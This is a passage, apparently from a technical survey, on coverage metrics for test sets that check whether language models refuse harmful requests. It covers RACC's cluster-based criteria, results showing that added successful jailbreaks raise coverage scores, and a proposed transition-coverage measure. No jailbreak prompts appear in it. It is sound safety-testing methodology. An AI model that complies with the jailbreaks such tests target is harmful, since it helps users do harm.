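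Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, make the substitution explicit and do measure test coverage. RACC assesses sets of prompts for testing whether a language model refuses harmful requests. A calibration set of 100 harmful prompts replaces the training data. RACC takes one vector per prompt from each of several middle layers, reduces it to 64 principal components and divides the calibration vectors into 32 clusters. Two of its six criteria closely resemble the original ones:

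- Semantic cluster coverage is the share of clusters that the test prompts visit, much like BSCov.
- Cluster boundary coverage is the share of clusters to which at least one test prompt belongs while lying more than a fixed distance from the centre.

The second always has a denominator of 32, so it avoids the thousands of boundary cells around a grid. But it has no upper limit on distance, so an unnatural prompt far from every cluster can still raise the score.

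Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompts to a basic test set and measured the relative change in each score. The averages over three language models on the SorryBench collection were:

| Added prompts | Cluster coverage | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.97% | +5.95% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | +0.35% | +3.02% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.00% | +1.56% |
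| Successful jailbreaks | +7.26% | +10.13% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Cluster coverage barely changed with rewordings or harmless prompts, whereas the average of five neuron-based criteria rose by 21.56% when Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts. Cluster coverage's low sensitivity to such prompts is an advantage for a tester who wants to avoid redundant tests.

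The evidence that it favours jailbreaks is weaker. The basic set already covered 83% of the 32 clusters, so the difference between 5.97% and 7.26% is only about a third of a cluster. The gap was larger on another collection, ORBench, where the figures were 13.22% and 26.78%. With 100 calibration prompts, each cluster represents only about three, so a different sample could move the cluster boundaries considerably.

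RACC's denominator is best understood as a list of topics to test. The list is useful if the calibration prompts represent the risks the tester cares about, but full coverage gives no evidence about risks missing from those prompts.

### Counting transitions in a language model

RACC has no counterpart to BTCov because it records each prompt as a single point in each layer, not as a sequence. A tester could easily add one. ReGA's 32 states allow at most 1,024 transitions, few enough to count and inspect. None of the detection methods above scores a test set by its transition coverage, so there is no evidence yet that covering more transitions would expose more failures in a transformer.

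Language models usually choose each output token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different traces, and rerunning it can raise BTCov. The tester would have to fix the random choices, report an average over several runs, or count only the transitions within the prompt.

Guided test generation may bring only modest gains. Ren and colleagues found that adding neuron coverage as a guide increased the number of adversarial samples for transformer language models by only 4.56%. Mamba would be a better model to try BTCov on first, because its state contains nearly all the history that can affect the next step.
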